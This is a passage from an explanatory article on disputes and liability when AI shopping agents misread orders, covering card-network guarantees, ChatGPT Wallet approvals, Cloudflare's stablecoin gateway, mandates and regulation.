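American Express would then pay the full price and other reasonable costs. It may refuse a claim if the request was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

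The misread order fits these terms well, because anyone can check whether a shoe is sold as waterproof. If the runner had asked for "really nice" trail shoes, the claim would probably fail. The guarantee also seems not to cover a case where a lie about a cheaper pair misled the agent, since the $180 shoes would still match the request. The runner would handle the false page and the theft through the ordinary dispute process, which the guarantee doesn't replace.

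The guarantee depends on specifications for registering agents, which American Express was still developing when it published these terms. The company also kept the right to change the terms at any time. Chargeflow notes that the announcement doesn't say whether the merchant would have to pay any of the cost.

American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa, which would need thousands of banks to agree.

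OpenAI has taken the opposite position. According to Chargeflow, OpenAI's terms say that it isn't the merchant and doesn't decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it to. It launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November for US subscribers to its Pro plan, who approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID. The approval covers the merchant, items, amount and delivery details, and users must approve again if any of these change. That should catch many misreadings, but a runner who glances at a picture of the ordinary shoes and approves them will find it hard to blame the agent.

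### What each record would prove

A dispute turns on evidence, and each scheme would supply a different part of it.

| What went wrong | cloudflare.pay name | Card-network record | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The order came from the runner's account, which nobody denies | Which agent paid, how much, and whether the runner approved | What the runner signed, which may differ from what the runner asked for |
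| False page | Nothing about the page | The price and the merchant | The shop's signed order, but perhaps not its description |
| Theft | The order came from the runner's account, which could mislead the shop | Whether anyone used the runner's passkey | Whether the order carries a valid approval |

A mandate, the signed record of what a user authorised, could even weaken the runner's case. The agent drafts it, so an agent that overlooked "waterproof" may have left the word out of the mandate too. If the runner approved the draft without noticing the omission, the signed mandate supports the shop. Only the original conversation would show what the runner had asked for.

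TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* lists what banks don't yet collect: the user's request, the agent's interpretation of it, and its reason for choosing one option over another. Visa's 120-day rule preserves the order confirmation, which shows what the agent bought but not why.

In the theft, a cloudflare.pay name would be most useful to investigators. Cloudflare would presumably have login records for the account and could see when somebody attached a new agent to it. But if the thief broke into the operator's service and used the runner's existing agent, Cloudflare's records might look normal, and the shop would see only the runner's familiar name.

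### Payment straight to the seller

Cloudflare once planned a larger role for itself in payments. Its 2025 trial, pay per crawl, lets publishers charge AI crawlers for pages. *Introducing pay per crawl* says that Cloudflare "acts as the Merchant of Record", the company that takes the payment as the seller and normally handles refunds and disputes. A crawler's owner that paid for a broken page could complain to Cloudflare.

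Cloudflare doesn't have that role in the Monetization Gateway, where the buyer pays the seller's wallet directly. Lohe and colleagues present "zero chargebacks" as an advantage of stablecoins. Search Engine Journal points out that Cloudflare still runs the wallet, the handle and the service that converts bank money into stablecoins.

If the agent bought the $180 shoes through the gateway, Cloudflare could know who owned the agent, check the payment and pass on the order, and still have no duty to refund anyone. The runner would have to persuade the shop to refund the money.

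A stablecoin's issuer can often freeze tokens, but FBT Gibbons says that issuers mostly do so at the request of a court or the police. A customer who gets the wrong shoes has no standard right to request a freeze. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, sets rules for issuers' reserves and for redeeming tokens for dollars, but doesn't create a system for disputing purchases. FBT Gibbons also says that Regulation E gives no protection when an agent pays through x402. That may be too sweeping when a company holds the consumer's balance in a wallet, but in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a proposal to extend the regulation to some stablecoin accounts.

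British customers are not much better off for now. The Treasury says stablecoins "are not currently regulated for the purposes of payment transactions". It plans to extend this regulation to coins issued in the UK, and perhaps later to those from countries whose rules it recognises. USDC, one of Lohe and colleagues' examples, would qualify only by one of those routes.

In an earlier plan for x402, Cloudflare proposed delaying settlement "to account for disputes". If the gateway held the runner's $180 for 14 days, the runner would have time to open the box and complain. Someone would then have to judge the complaint, which costs money, and honest shops would wait two weeks to be paid. The delay would make stablecoins much safer for someone buying shoes, but it isn't worth the trouble for a two-cent request.

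### Who should bear the loss

Visa's rule reflects the case for charging the user. The runner chose the agent, set its limits and could have asked to approve the order. If people never paid for their agents' mistakes, they would have little reason to set careful limits. But no user can inspect an AI model for faults, and the traveller with the useless ticket had already set sensible limits.

The case for charging the operator is that only the operator can fix the agent. One fix could prevent the same misreading for thousands of customers, and an operator that paid for errors would have a strong reason to make it. FBT Gibbons advises banks to ask AI companies for indemnities, or promises to cover the banks' losses, partly because those companies generally aren't covered by the rules that make banks test their own models. An operator could fairly reply that it doesn't write the shops' pages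 and can't refund $180 whenever somebody asks for "nice" shoes and dislikes the result.

Merchants bear many of these losses today, for a practical reason: a shop can take back an unused item and resell it, which a bank or AI company can't do. The shop also controls its own product descriptions. But it can't see the conversation in which the agent went wrong, and disputes take up its time even when it wins.

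Too many disputes can also bring a merchant under a card network's monitoring programme. In the United States and the EU, a merchant reaches Visa's threshold when fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and equal 1.5% of its online card sales. In an invented example from Chargeflow, customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agents' orders, and agents place a fifth of all orders, which makes the overall rate 1.68%. Nobody has published the real dispute rate for agents' orders.

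Networks and banks can spread a loss over millions of customers, so a rare $180 mistake costs each customer almost nothing. They also see enough purchases to notice when one agent keeps making mistakes. American Express' guarantee is based on this reasoning. The guarantee becomes expensive if mistakes are common, and cardholders or merchants would pay for it through fees. The Consumer Bankers Association has warned that agents' errors could overwhelm banks' dispute systems, according to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*.

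Dividing losses by cause seems fairer than giving them all to one party. The operator would pay for the misreading, the shop for the false page and the bank for the theft. But the cause is hard to prove. The operator keeps the best evidence of a misreading, the agent's own log, and would have to pay if the log showed a mistake. In September EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, published a draft that doesn't say who should pay but would reduce this problem by using a shared service to store what the consumer approved.
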